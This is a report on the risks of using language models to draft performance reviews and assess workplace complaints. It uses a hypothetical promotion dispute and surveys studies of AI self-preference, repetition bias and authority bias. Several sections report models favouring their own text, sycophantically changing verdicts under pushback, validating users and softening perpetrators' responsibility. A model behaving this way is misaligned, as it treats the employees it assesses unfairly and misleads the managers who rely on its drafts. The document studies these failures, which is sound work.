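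### Text that AI has written or polished

An employee who asks a chatbot to improve a self-evaluation may also sway a model that assesses it. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written résumés from before AI writing tools became common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of it. A model then compared its own summary with the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé, and chose the one it judged stronger.

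Eight of the nine models chose their own résumé summary more often than the human one. After the researchers adjusted for measurable features such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the gap was 67 to 82 percentage points for the larger models. GPT-4o's 82-point gap corresponds to choosing its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

A model that writes a summary from scratch could also choose better facts, which would be a good reason to prefer its summary. Xu and colleagues therefore ran another version in which the models improved only the wording of the human summary, as an employee might ask a chatbot to do. The preference was generally weaker, but most models still showed it. The researchers also compared three models' choices with human readers' choices. Each model consistently chose its own summary, even when the readers thought the human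 one was better.

The researchers then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, five candidates appeared twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with one written by the judging model, and the model picked four of the ten for interview. Depending on the occupation, the versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. Sales and accounting had some of the largest gaps.

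Xu and colleagues had asked for summaries of ordinary length, because models often prefer longer text. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested models for 12 such biases and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo was more susceptible to length than to any of the others. Stronger models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still highly susceptible to several of the 12.

### Résumés with the same qualifications

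There is some evidence that newer models are less swayed by wording. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of résumés with the same qualifications but different wording and different signs of race and gender. The models could choose one or decline. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 correctly declined in 82% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and the set of résumés. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did so in only 18% to 50%.

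This is consistent with the preference for AI-written summaries. Xu's models had to choose, so even a slight preference could decide the result, while Castleman's could rate the candidates as tied. AI had also reworded the résumés in Castleman's pairs, so neither candidate had the disadvantage of unaided writing. For an employer, the comparison suggests that requiring a model to rank two employees is riskier than allowing it to rate them as equal.

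Castleman and colleagues also tested pairs in which one résumé had more of the qualifications listed in the job advert. On average, the models chose the better résumé 85% of the time when the difference was an educational credential, and 81% when it was a "soft skill" such as passion or curiosity. The researchers count both choices as correct because the advert listed the trait. But unlike a degree, which an employer can verify, the word "passionate" can be added to a résumé without evidence, and it swayed the models almost as much. A model assessing someone from a file full of phrases like "strong communicator" may therefore give those phrases too much weight.

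Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested whether candidates' scores stay stable when only the presentation of their resumes changes. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented each one's qualifications in five ways: as bullet points, as paragraphs, with extra summary text, with AI polish, and with the kind of errors software makes when extracting text from a document. Six small open models scored every version.

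Changing the presentation changed the result of 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates, depending on the model. A fifth of the original pairs were equally qualified, so a tiny change in score could create or break a tie. For one model, layout errors changed more decisions than AI polish did (47% against 40%). The study therefore shows that these models' decisions are unstable when presentation changes, but it doesn't show that the models prefer polished text. A current commercial model might be more stable.

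### The missing test on performance reviews

A search of research preprints found no controlled experiment that varied how persuasive a self-evaluation was and measured the effect on an AI-drafted performance review. The nearest evidence on workplace-style feedback comes from teaching. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), models tended to score their own feedback higher than human experts did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower. A model might likewise undervalue Omar's blunt notes compared with comments a chatbot wrote for Lena.

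Most of these studies measure a score or a choice, but a model might also copy Dana's wording into a draft, even if that wording wouldn't change how it rated her. If she writes that she "drove" the migration, the draft may say that she drove it, because the model's job is to rewrite source text. None of the hiring experiments would detect this, so a model that did well in them could still write a biased review.

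### True facts from one side

One-sided selection is harder to test than style, because the reader has to notice what was left out. Suttle and Lillis ran a related experiment with their court cases. Each model first decided a case from the facts alone. It then received the same facts with an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had rejected, and no argument for the other side.

| Model | Changed its decision | Changed it when its earlier answer was also included |
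|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7–11% | 10–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11–18% | 55–66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17–19% | 6–11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74–76% | 46–59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81–93% | 65–69% |

The ranges cover different reasoning settings. When they started afresh, the large commercial models mostly kept their decisions, while the others usually switched. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched far more often when the new argument came as a reply to its first answer in the same conversation. Suttle and Lillis connect this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A manager who objects to a draft in the same chat may therefore get a different assessment from one who adds the objection to the file and starts again.

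Even the low figures offer limited reassurance about Dana's self-evaluation, because the models in the experiment always had a full summary of the facts to check the one-sided argument against. If Dana chose all the facts in the file, a model could interpret them correctly and still produce a misleading draft. A model can compare her version with the log and the other accounts, but they don't cover the disputes she says she settled, so it can't determine whether she left out any she made worse.

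### Who gains from persuasive writing

Confident writers are the clearest beneficiaries. The modest employees in the earlier self-promotion research already choose weaker words for equal work, and a model that marks down hesitant wording would disadvantage them further. Women may be marked down slightly more than men. Kharchenko and colleagues cite research in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words in job interviews and men used 20.3. That difference is small, so the larger unfairness is probably between people who hedge a lot and people who hardly hedge.

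In *Style over Substance?*, whether the writing style was native or non-native had a much smaller effect than confidence did, and the effect varied between models. Someone writing in a second language may still find it harder to sound confident. AI tools can help with that, which makes access to them more important.

Using the right AI tool may also give people an advantage. If a company drafts reviews with the same model that some employees use for their self-evaluations, Xu and colleagues' results suggest that those employees will have an advantage over colleagues who write unaided. Their advantage over users of other tools is less predictable, since GPT-4o, for example, chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own. Giving everyone the same assistant would remove some of the unfairness, but it wouldn't help employees who prefer to write for themselves.

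In the promotion case, Priya could easily lose out. Dana has a reason to polish her self-evaluation and can take her time over it. Priya may have written her complaint in one sitting, while angry and unsure how much she could prove. If the draft presents Dana's account as clearer and more credible, the difference may come entirely from the conditions in which they wrote.

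## Combining several accounts that may not be independent

Priya's hurried wording would matter less if someone else described the same events. Agreement between accounts is often the best evidence a panel can get about work that leaves no record. But a second account adds evidence only if its author would have been less likely to write it had the claim been false.

Suppose two peers each write that Dana settled the team's disputes, and each account on its own has a likelihood ratio of 3. (These numbers are again illustrative.) The first account raises even odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. If the second peer reached the same view independently, the odds triple again to 9 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.9. If the second peer copied the first, the second account would read the same whether or not Dana settled anything, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.75.

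The panel therefore needs the second account's ratio given that the first one exists:

odds after both = odds before × ratio of the first × ratio of the second, given the first

### What a partly dependent account adds

Colleagues who talk to each other usually fall between these extremes. Suppose each peer would support the claim with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, which gives the ratio of 3. The second peer has a 0.5 chance of repeating the first and otherwise gives an independent view. Once the first has supported the claim, the second will too with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if it is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The ratio for the second account is therefore only 1.33, so it raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.75 to 0.8.

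*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a standard formula for larger groups. If the errors in *k* reports follow bell curves of equal spread, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the reports are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5 independent ones, and even a hundred are worth less than 2.

They also calculated exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. The middle column below shows their results for three agreeing reports from one source. The last column applies the same model to accounts right 75% of the time, so each has a ratio of 3.

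| Correlation between reports | Worth in independent reports | Belief after three accounts, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Nobody can measure the correlation between Dana's colleagues' accounts, so the table is only a guide, but it shows how quickly extra accounts lose value. At a correlation of 0.3, the third account adds less than a fifth of what an independent one would.

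### Friends, rumours and chosen reviewers

Friendship can produce agreement without any copying. Suppose two of Dana's friends praise her, and there is a 50% chance that both would have praised her whatever happened. Otherwise, each gives a frank view, with the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. Praise from one friend then has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33, and praise from both has a ratio of 0.68 / 0.52, or 1.31. The second friend's praise adds no support, because praise from both also makes it more likely that they spoke only out of loyalty.

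When a claim spreads as a rumour, its source is hard to see. If Omar tells two colleagues that Dana was hard to reach, and both put it in their feedback, the panel has three mentions of the problem, but only Omar observed it. The stakes table lists those two colleagues as neutral, but their statements on this point should still be discounted for Omar's rivalry, since they have only his word for it.

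Letting Dana choose her reviewers makes their agreement weaker evidence, even if each of them writes honestly and alone. Suppose eight colleagues worked with her, each would support her claim with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, and she knows what each would write. The probability that she can find the two supporters she needs is 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false, so their joint likelihood ratio is about 2 instead of 9. Belief in the claim rises to 0.67, less than it would after one supporting account from a randomly chosen colleague. If she can choose from 20 colleagues, the ratio falls to about 1.07. The manager can avoid most of this problem by asking everyone who worked closely on the migration, or by picking some of the reviewers.

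### When people with opposed interests agree

Suppose Lena and Omar both say Dana designed the migration plan. Lena would say so with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. Omar would rarely credit a rival, so his probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.03. Their ratios are 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 15 and raise the probability that Dana designed the plan from 0.5 to 0.94.

Most of that comes from Omar, whose statement goes against his interest. But if the claim were false, his agreement with Lena would also be harder to explain than agreement between two friends. Loyalty could account for Lena's praise but not for Omar's, so the panel would need a separate explanation for each.

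Omar and Priya, by contrast, both have something to gain if Dana looks bad. Their agreement could still be good evidence, but not because their interests are opposed. People with opposed interests may also rely on the same source. If Lena and Omar both learned about the plan from a presentation Dana gave, they are repeating what she said.

### Repetition against the source

Language models are often influenced by how many times a claim appears. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model saw two tables about the same fictional person, place or other entity. The tables gave different answers for one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between them.

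The researchers first recorded the probability that a model gave each answer when neither table had a source. They then attached a source to each table and measured the change. If naming a government agency for answer A and a social media user for answer B raised A's probability from 50% to 70%, the agency's advantage would be 20 percentage points. They showed every pair in both orders because order also affects models' answers.

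Eleven of the 13 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above named people and social media users. Schuster and colleagues tested whether a larger number of sources could overturn that ranking by setting one government table against a social media claim in three versions.

| Version of the social media claim | Average change in the preference score |
|---|---|
| Two users, with a table each | 33.9 points |
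| The same two users, named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 points |

In the first and third versions, the models switched to the social media claim. In the second, they stayed with the government's claim, although that version had the same two supporters as the first. So the models were responding mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of people supporting a claim. Instructing the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

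Training worked better. The researchers kept a frozen original of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and trained a copy to minimise this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term keeps the copy's ordinary preferences close to the original's. The second trains the copy to answer a prompt that repeats a table as the original would answer the prompt without the repeat. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when a government source competed with an unsourced claim. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

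This is promising, but the researchers trained only one small model, and the tests used neat tables and forced choices. An employer using a commercial model usually can't retrain it, but can remove repeated claims from the file before the model drafts the assessment. Repetition in workplace accounts is harder to find than two identical tables, though.

### Copies in other words

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested how repetition affects language models, using news reports about invented people. With one report, Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6% of the false claims and Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21%. With three identical reports from different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none and phi4 accepted 62%, so the appearance of several sources mattered too.

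A note explaining that the three reports were reprints of one story had no significant effect on either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, rejected every claim that came with the note, including the true ones, though it had accepted 64% of the false claims when given a single report and no note. A warning about shared origins can therefore make a model disregard the original account as well as the copies.

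In a simulated news stream, showing the model only one report from each group of copies reduced the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. The share of true claims it accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. But the software that matched similar text found none of the copies that a language model had reworded. A second detector, which looked for new names, numbers and quotations, caught most of those copies but only 17% of the articles in which journalists had reworked a shared source.

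Colleagues who repeat a rumour will probably resemble the journalists, since each tells it in their own way and adds something. If they also polish their feedback with a chatbot, looking for matching text will be even less useful. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that paraphrased repetition can sway models' answers, though larger models were generally steadier.

### Newer models and shared origins

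Some models give repeated reports less weight than separate observations. Zhang and colleagues found that repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 percentage points, and having a second speaker pass on the same report changed them by 5.7 points. When the second speaker gave a separate original observation instead, the choices changed by 58.7 points. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that most models heavily discount exact repetitions.

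The newest models can be very accurate when the prompt describes the dependence in full. In the yes-or-no test, Shao and colleagues told the models how the reports arose and how strongly they were correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave three agreeing reports almost exactly the right weight of 1.70. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them at 2.64. Even when the reports were pure copies, it weighted them at 2.91.

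Real files don't include the correlations between accounts. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models on sets of neutrally written web pages that all made the same claim. Each set had two versions that differed only in which pages cited which, so that the claim had one origin in one version and two in the other. The table shows how often six of the models presented the claim as established fact.

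| Model | One shared origin | Two separate origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 93% |
| o3 | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |

Only the first three changed their answers decisively, and none of the six models missing from the table did. These pages showed their citations, but a colleague who repeats Omar's remark may not mention him.

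A model may count two reports as independent evidence even when it recognises that they share an origin. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 recognised in all ten attempts that two medical reports came from the same trial, but still treated the later report as independent support in four attempts out of five. Grouping the reports by trial removed the error for GPT-5.5 but not for the Qwen and Gemma models.

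### Rank and reputation

A manager's opinion of Dana may carry more weight in a draft than a junior developer's, just because of the job title. This seems not to have been tested directly on performance reviews, but models respond to status in other settings. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had pairs of AI agents play people of different rank, with one trying to persuade the other. The persuader succeeded more often when it had the higher status. The gap was smaller in larger models, including GPT-5, but did not disappear.

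Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small open models medical questions with hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models followed the hints more when they were attributed to someone with more authority. This is a weaker warning than it first appears, because deferring to a senior doctor on a medical question is usually sensible. Seniority is less informative about whether Dana answered her phone during an outage, since a junior developer on the call would know better than a director who was asleep.

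Models are also poor at telling which sources deserve trust. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, including GPT-5. In each trial, a model answered a question with a number, was told that one of 132 news sites gave a different number, and answered again. The sites' popularity and reliability varied independently.

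The size of the change had a correlation of 0.07 with the site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability, so the models nearly ignored the source. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true claims but no better at favouring reliable sites.

This seems to conflict with the clear rankings that Schuster and colleagues found. But the experiments differed: one made models choose between obviously different kinds of source, and the other asked them to revise a number after seeing information from a single news site. A model could easily prefer a government agency to a social media user and still barely distinguish a careful newspaper from a careless one. The workplace equivalent would be a model that takes account of who is a director but not of whose past feedback has proved accurate.

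Asking the models to rate the site's reliability before they answered again raised the correlation between their answers and its actual reliability from about 0.03 to 0.089. Their ratings were moderately accurate, and their answers tracked those ratings more closely than actual reliability. A similar step for a review would be to have the model note, before using each account, what its author could have seen. It is unknown whether this would help as much with colleagues as with news sites.

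An AI agent's preference for certain sources can also outweigh their content. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI agents as they searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the agent selected only one of them. The agent selected the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a website the agent tended to favour and the better item came from one it tended to avoid. It did so 2% of the time when the websites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both were neutral.

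Other differences between the items could explain part of that gap, so Song and colleagues also swapped the website labels without changing the descriptions. The same item did better under a favoured label for every model in every field. Missing information in the descriptions seemed to strengthen this preference. When a product page gave no price, some agents assumed that a favoured shop would be cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products weakened the preference by 3 to 28 percentage points in all five models tested this way.

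Choosing a hotel is very different from assessing Dana, but the result suggests a simple precaution. If her manager writes only that she "lacks presence", a model may rely on the manager's position to fill in what is missing. Asking the manager when this came up and what happened gives the model details to use instead. The file can also describe each author by their contact with the work, such as "joined the daily migration calls", and leave out job titles until the draft is finished.

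### Tracing claims to the people who saw them

Before drafting, someone should trace every claim that could affect the decision to the first person who observed it. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that two documents can share an origin for one claim and have separate origins for another, so each claim has to be traced separately. For example, a colleague might repeat Omar's complaint about availability and also describe a planning meeting they attended.

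Suppose Dana's panel collects two more pieces of feedback, and her availability now comes up three times.

| Mention | Who observed it | New observers |
|---|---|---|
| Omar: Dana was hard to reach when things broke | Omar | 1 |
| Dana's manager: "I'm told she can be hard to reach" | Omar, who told the manager | 0 |
| A tester: "People say she's hard to get hold of" | Unknown until someone asks | 0 for now |

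The file contains only one observer, who wants the same job as Dana, so a draft that says "several colleagues found Dana hard to reach" would present one person's observations as a pattern.

The opposite mistake is to treat everyone who discusses the same event as a single source. If the tester and Omar both tried to call Dana during the outage, they are two observers, even though they describe the same evening. Shao and colleagues found that an instruction to count each source only once made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate when reports from the same source were in fact independent. The models' answers typically moved about 0.2 away from the correct probability. A rule such as "count each team once" could discard good evidence in the same way.

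Tracing will sometimes fail because people forget where they heard things, and *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) notes that missing links can conceal dependence. Even separate observers can share a bias, as Dana's friends do. It helps to request feedback before colleagues discuss the review with one another, and to ask on the form whether the respondent saw the event or heard about it. If nobody can establish the origin of the tester's remark, the AI should record it in the file as "origin unknown" and not count it as a second observer.

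The result should go to the drafting model as a separate entry beside each claim, because a prose summary can lose it. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it correctly identified 97 of 100 claims with a weak or circular origin. When it then answered from its own written summary, it presented 76 of the 100 as established. That number fell to 3 when its own label was attached to the summary.

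Wrong labels can also mislead the models that receive them. When Jiao and colleagues used a deliberately weak model to do the tracing, the models that received its wrong labels accepted 159 of 164 badly sourced claims. A drafting model can suggest where a claim came from, but the manager should confirm the source with the people concerned whenever the claim could change the outcome.

Anyone who disagrees needs an entry too. If a developer writes that Dana answered every call during the outage, a summary of "the general view" would probably leave that out. In Shao and colleagues' model, three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 count as 1.70 independent ones, but if one of the three disagrees, the group counts as only one. Dropping the dissenter makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The developer's account may also be the only one from someone on the call, in which case it deserves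 more weight than any number of people repeating what Omar said.

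## Handling complaints and conflicting accounts of the same events

When a developer contradicts Omar about Dana's availability, the panel can record both accounts and move on. Priya's complaint is harder because a mistake either way could do serious harm. Dana may lose the promotion and her reputation if the panel wrongly believes Priya, while wrongly dismissing the complaint would deny Priya credit for weeks of work and may leave her reporting to the person who took it.

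Everyone involved has an interest in the outcome. Priya has a poor rating to contest, and Dana has a reason to deny the allegation whether or not it is true. The employer may want to avoid a lawsuit, keep a valued employee or finish the promotion round on time. A manager who tells the drafting model to "keep the complaint in proportion" could be acting on one of those interests without noticing.

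### When a motive is also evidence

Dana's poor rating of Priya could have given Priya a motive to make a false complaint. It could also be a result of the conduct Priya is complaining about, because a poor rating would have helped Dana if she wanted to pass off Priya's code as her own.

Suppose, for illustration, that without the poor rating from Dana, Priya would complain with probability 0.5 if Dana had taken credit for her work and 0.1 if Dana hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 5, so a complaint raises belief in the allegation from 0.5 to 0.83. The rating makes Priya readier to complain in both cases, so the probabilities might become 0.7 and 0.3, which lowers the ratio to 2.33 and the resulting belief to 0.70. But suppose Dana was also twice as likely to rate Priya poorly if Dana had taken the credit. The rating is then also evidence for the allegation, with a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying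 the two ratios gives 4.67, which brings belief back up to 0.82.

That last step depends on why Dana gave the rating. If the log shows that Priya missed several deadlines, the rating would be about as likely whether or not her complaint is true, and only the discount would remain. The panel should find out the reason for the rating, and the order of events, before it holds the rating against Priya. If Priya told a colleague in March that Dana was presenting her code as her own, and the rating came in May, the rating can't have prompted what she said in March.

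### The factors investigators use

Workplace investigators often face conflicting accounts, and many use a short list of credibility factors to assess them. In the United States, people often attribute the list to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. The EEOC included the factors in its 1999 guidance on harassment by supervisors. It replaced that guidance with *Enforcement Guidance on Harassment in the Workplace* (2024), which left them out, as the law firm Fisher Phillips noted in *EEOC provides employers with key workplace investigation tips*. On 22 January 2026, the commission voted 2–1 to rescind the 2024 guidance too. In its announcement (2026), the EEOC stressed that the laws against discrimination, harassment and retaliation have not changed.

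The Florida law firm WSH Law concludes in a June 2026 article that no formal federal guidance on how to investigate is now in effect. The firm still recommends the factors because they come from the law of evidence, jury instructions and long practice in the courts. An employer can use them, but shouldn't describe them as current EEOC policy.

Acas, a public advisory body in Britain, publishes current guidance on workplace investigations. Its web page on deciding whether to investigate, *Step 1*, says that employment tribunals consider whether an employer has followed the Acas Code of Practice. The longer guide, *Conducting workplace investigations* (2021), tells investigators to look for evidence that undermines an allegation as well as evidence that supports it, and to ask tactfully about a witness's relationships and motives. If the facts remain in dispute, the investigator decides which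 version is more likely than not to be true.

The table combines the traditional factors with two that WSH Law adds, consistency and detail.

| Factor | What the investigator asks | What a text-only model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Corroboration | Does a record or another person support the account? | Compare the documents in the file and list missing ones, but not interview anyone |
| Plausibility | Could it have happened in this workplace? | Spot impossible dates or roles, with little knowledge of how the team really works |
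| Motive to falsify | Does either side have a reason to misstate the facts? | Use the stakes table for both sides, without guessing further |
| Consistency | Does the account stay the same on the main points? | Compare several statements, but not ask the person to explain a difference |
| Detail | Is the account specific? | Note what is specific, without treating it as proof |
| Past record | Have earlier investigations found similar conduct? | Report confirmed findings, if human resources supplies them |
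| Demeanour | How did the person behave when questioned? | Nothing |

In WSH Law's method, corroboration comes first and carries the most weight. It includes a message or remark from around the time of the event, which is weaker evidence than an eyewitness account but may predate any motive to invent the story. Past records need more care than the table suggests, because a confirmed finding against Dana wouldn't prove this complaint, and an earlier complaint by Priya that led to no finding wouldn't make her dishonest.

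Demeanour is the disputed factor in judging credibility. The EEOC's 1999 list of factors included whether a person seemed to be telling the truth, while Acas warns against judging people by their body language. WSH Law calls demeanour the weakest indicator, because honest people may be anxious and liars may be calm, and says some investigators ignore it. A drafting model loses little by having no access to demeanour, as long as it doesn't use the tone of a written account as a substitute.

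### Doubting the accuser and protecting the accused

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer gives someone's word less credibility than it deserves because of prejudice. One of her examples is Marge Sherwood in *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, who rightly suspects Ripley of murder but whose suspicion is dismissed as female intuition. Fricker does not count honest misjudgments made without prejudice as testimonial injustice.

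By that definition, discounting Priya's word because she has a documented stake isn't unjust in itself. It becomes unjust if the reader doubts her more because she is a woman, junior or foreign, or because calling her "resentful" fits a stereotype the reader holds. Fricker proposes that hearers notice when prejudice may have lowered their trust, and raise it to compensate.

The usual reply is that the accused is also owed some scepticism toward the accuser, since a finding would punish Dana. Andrea Lucas, then the EEOC's acting chair, took this position in *Restoring and Protecting the Presumption of Innocence in the EEO Complaint Process* (2025). She told federal agencies that the person alleging discrimination always bears the burden of proving it. She also argued that presuming innocence helps uncover the truth, because an accused employee who expects a fair hearing is more likely to cooperate.

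Fricker's account doesn't really conflict with this. Her other main example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whom a white jury disbelieves when he denies a rape he didn't commit. Testimonial injustice can therefore happen to the accused as well as the accuser.

WSH Law cites a federal appeals court ruling, *Baldwin v. Blue Cross/Blue Shield of Alabama*, under which an employer need not credit uncorroborated statements that the alleged harasser disputes. Such a rule protects people from false accusations, but it also makes misconduct safest where there are no witnesses. Weighing testimony more fairly can't remove that problem, though a manager can reduce it by looking hard for messages and remarks from the time of the events.

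The panel can ease much of the remaining disagreement by separating what it believes from what it does. It can think Priya is probably right and still decline to penalise Dana, since a belief held with 60% confidence would be wrong four times in ten. Declining to penalise Dana doesn't mean that Priya lied. The panel can't justify testing one side harder than the other. If it discounts Priya's complaint because of her rating, it must also discount Dana's denial because of the promotion.

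### How models judge a story from one side

A complaint tells one side of a story, as do posts on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where users describe a conflict and others vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. *ELEPHANT* (2025) used these posts to measure social sycophancy, the tendency to protect users' feelings and their view of themselves. Models often said that posters were not in the wrong when the forum had decided they were. On a separate set of open-ended questions, models validated the user's emotions in 76% of answers on average, significantly more than people did.

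The forum's votes are a doubtful standard, because the voters also read only one side. A better test gives a model the same conflict from each person's point of view. A model that sides with whoever is writing will then contradict itself, regardless of which account is true. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this moral sycophancy. It also reports differences between using a model in a chat app and accessing it directly through software, so a manager's trial in a chat app may not predict how a company's own system would behave.

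Models don't always favour the narrator. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered the content of such stories and found that 12.4% of verdicts changed. The models treated the narrative perspective as evidence about blame, even when the conflict was the same. In one story, 24 of the 26 changed verdicts went from clearing the narrator to blaming them. Verdicts that nobody was at fault were the least stable, changing 30.2% of the time. That may be the right verdict if Dana and Priya mean different things by "led".

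### When the model talks to one of the parties

Some employers may use a chatbot to take complaints, which carries a risk that reading a written complaint doesn't. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) split 100 of the Reddit posts into segments and showed them one at a time to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After each segment, they recorded the probability each model gave to the poster being at fault.

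In one version, the model received the facts in order. In the other, it discussed the conflict with a second model playing the poster, who stated the facts neutrally, accepted blame or defended their actions. The models gave a lower probability of fault when they took part in a conversation. This bias was strongest early on, when they had read mostly background, and the larger models reduced it as they learned what the poster had done.

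By the end, conversation had made the models less accurate about posters who were at fault and more accurate about those who weren't, so overall error changed little for most models. The poster's style had no clear effect on the final verdict, but it affected the replies. When posters blamed themselves, the models argued against warranted blame in 6% to 20% of turns, compared with at most 5% for the other styles. The models shifted responsibility to third parties in 14% to 19% of turns in all three styles.

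These are older and fairly small models, and the "right" answers were again decided by Reddit votes. But if Priya told her story to a chatbot that kept reassuring her, its summary might mix its own sympathy with her evidence. Her original words are a better source. The chatbot should also ask Dana the same questions.

Repeated questioning has a similar effect. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to explain 604 invented, deliberately ambiguous social episodes. In their first answers, the models gave more negative explanations than positive ones overall (30% against 18%), but explanations that reflected on the narrator were more often positive (18%) than negative (10%).

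The researchers then had a scripted user ask three more times for an interpretation, without adding facts. They scored how far the answers favoured the narrator, with 100 meaning that every interpretation did so with high certainty. The average rose from 3.8 to 17.7. The last question asked for a clearer answer, which could explain part of the rise, but models that received the same question with no earlier conversation were less certain and less favourable to the narrator. The episodes were synthetic and another model did the scoring, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the change. A manager who repeatedly asks what really happened may get a firmer answer because of the repetition.

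### Ambiguous behaviour and early conclusions

Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can leave an ambiguous situation unresolved in *What Did They Mean?*. They wrote 24 prompts, including some about a supervisor who had turned cold for no stated reason, and collected 72 answers from GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. Only nine answers preserved the uncertainty. All 18 answers about workplace hierarchies recommended an action that assumed a particular reading of events. Many answers used words such as "maybe" but still built towards a single explanation.

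In the study, 13 of 36 answers developed the involved person's own interpretation when that person told the story, compared with 7 of 36 when someone else described a comparable situation, a difference that could be due to chance. One researcher coded all the answers, and the model had been prompted to help someone "interpret" the situation, which invites an interpretation. The study is better evidence that models resolve ambiguity than that they favor the narrator.

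A draft about a complaint can use hedged wording and still favor one account. In "Dana may have felt pressure to present the work as her own", the "may" applies only to the pressure, and the sentence assumes that she did present the work that way.

### How responsibility disappears in a retelling

If the model read only Priya's complaint, she would benefit from being the narrator, and she might also benefit from models' favorable view of people who report wrongdoing. But retelling the events can help the accused instead. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three small commercial models rewrite 2,000 news articles, once as a summary and once as a story from an assigned narrator's perspective. Two other models then compared each version with the original to look for changes in who had done what to whom.

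Changes that removed the person responsible, or cut the link between an act and its result, were rare in summaries and six to seven times as common in stories. Of the distortions that affected the perpetrator and had a clear direction, 67.4% made the perpetrator look less responsible. One article reported that a man had allegedly raped his former partner, but in the story their conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault", which made the conversation the subject of the sentence instead of the man.

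Fact-checking didn't reliably catch distortions of responsibility. In the main check, 562 stories contained nothing that contradicted their source, yet at least one judge found such a distortion in 34% of them. The two judges agreed on a distortion in only 27 of the 562, and three of the researchers disagreed about which changes a narrator's viewpoint could justify. How often this happens is therefore uncertain, but the kind of sentence that does it is easy to recognise.

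A summary in Dana's file might read "credit for the final code was not fully shared", which doesn't contradict any account or accuse anyone. The manager can avoid this by asking the drafting model to name who allegedly did each act, and by never asking for "the story of what happened". The summary must also identify Priya as the person making the allegation, so that it isn't presented as fact.

### Retaliation and counter-complaints

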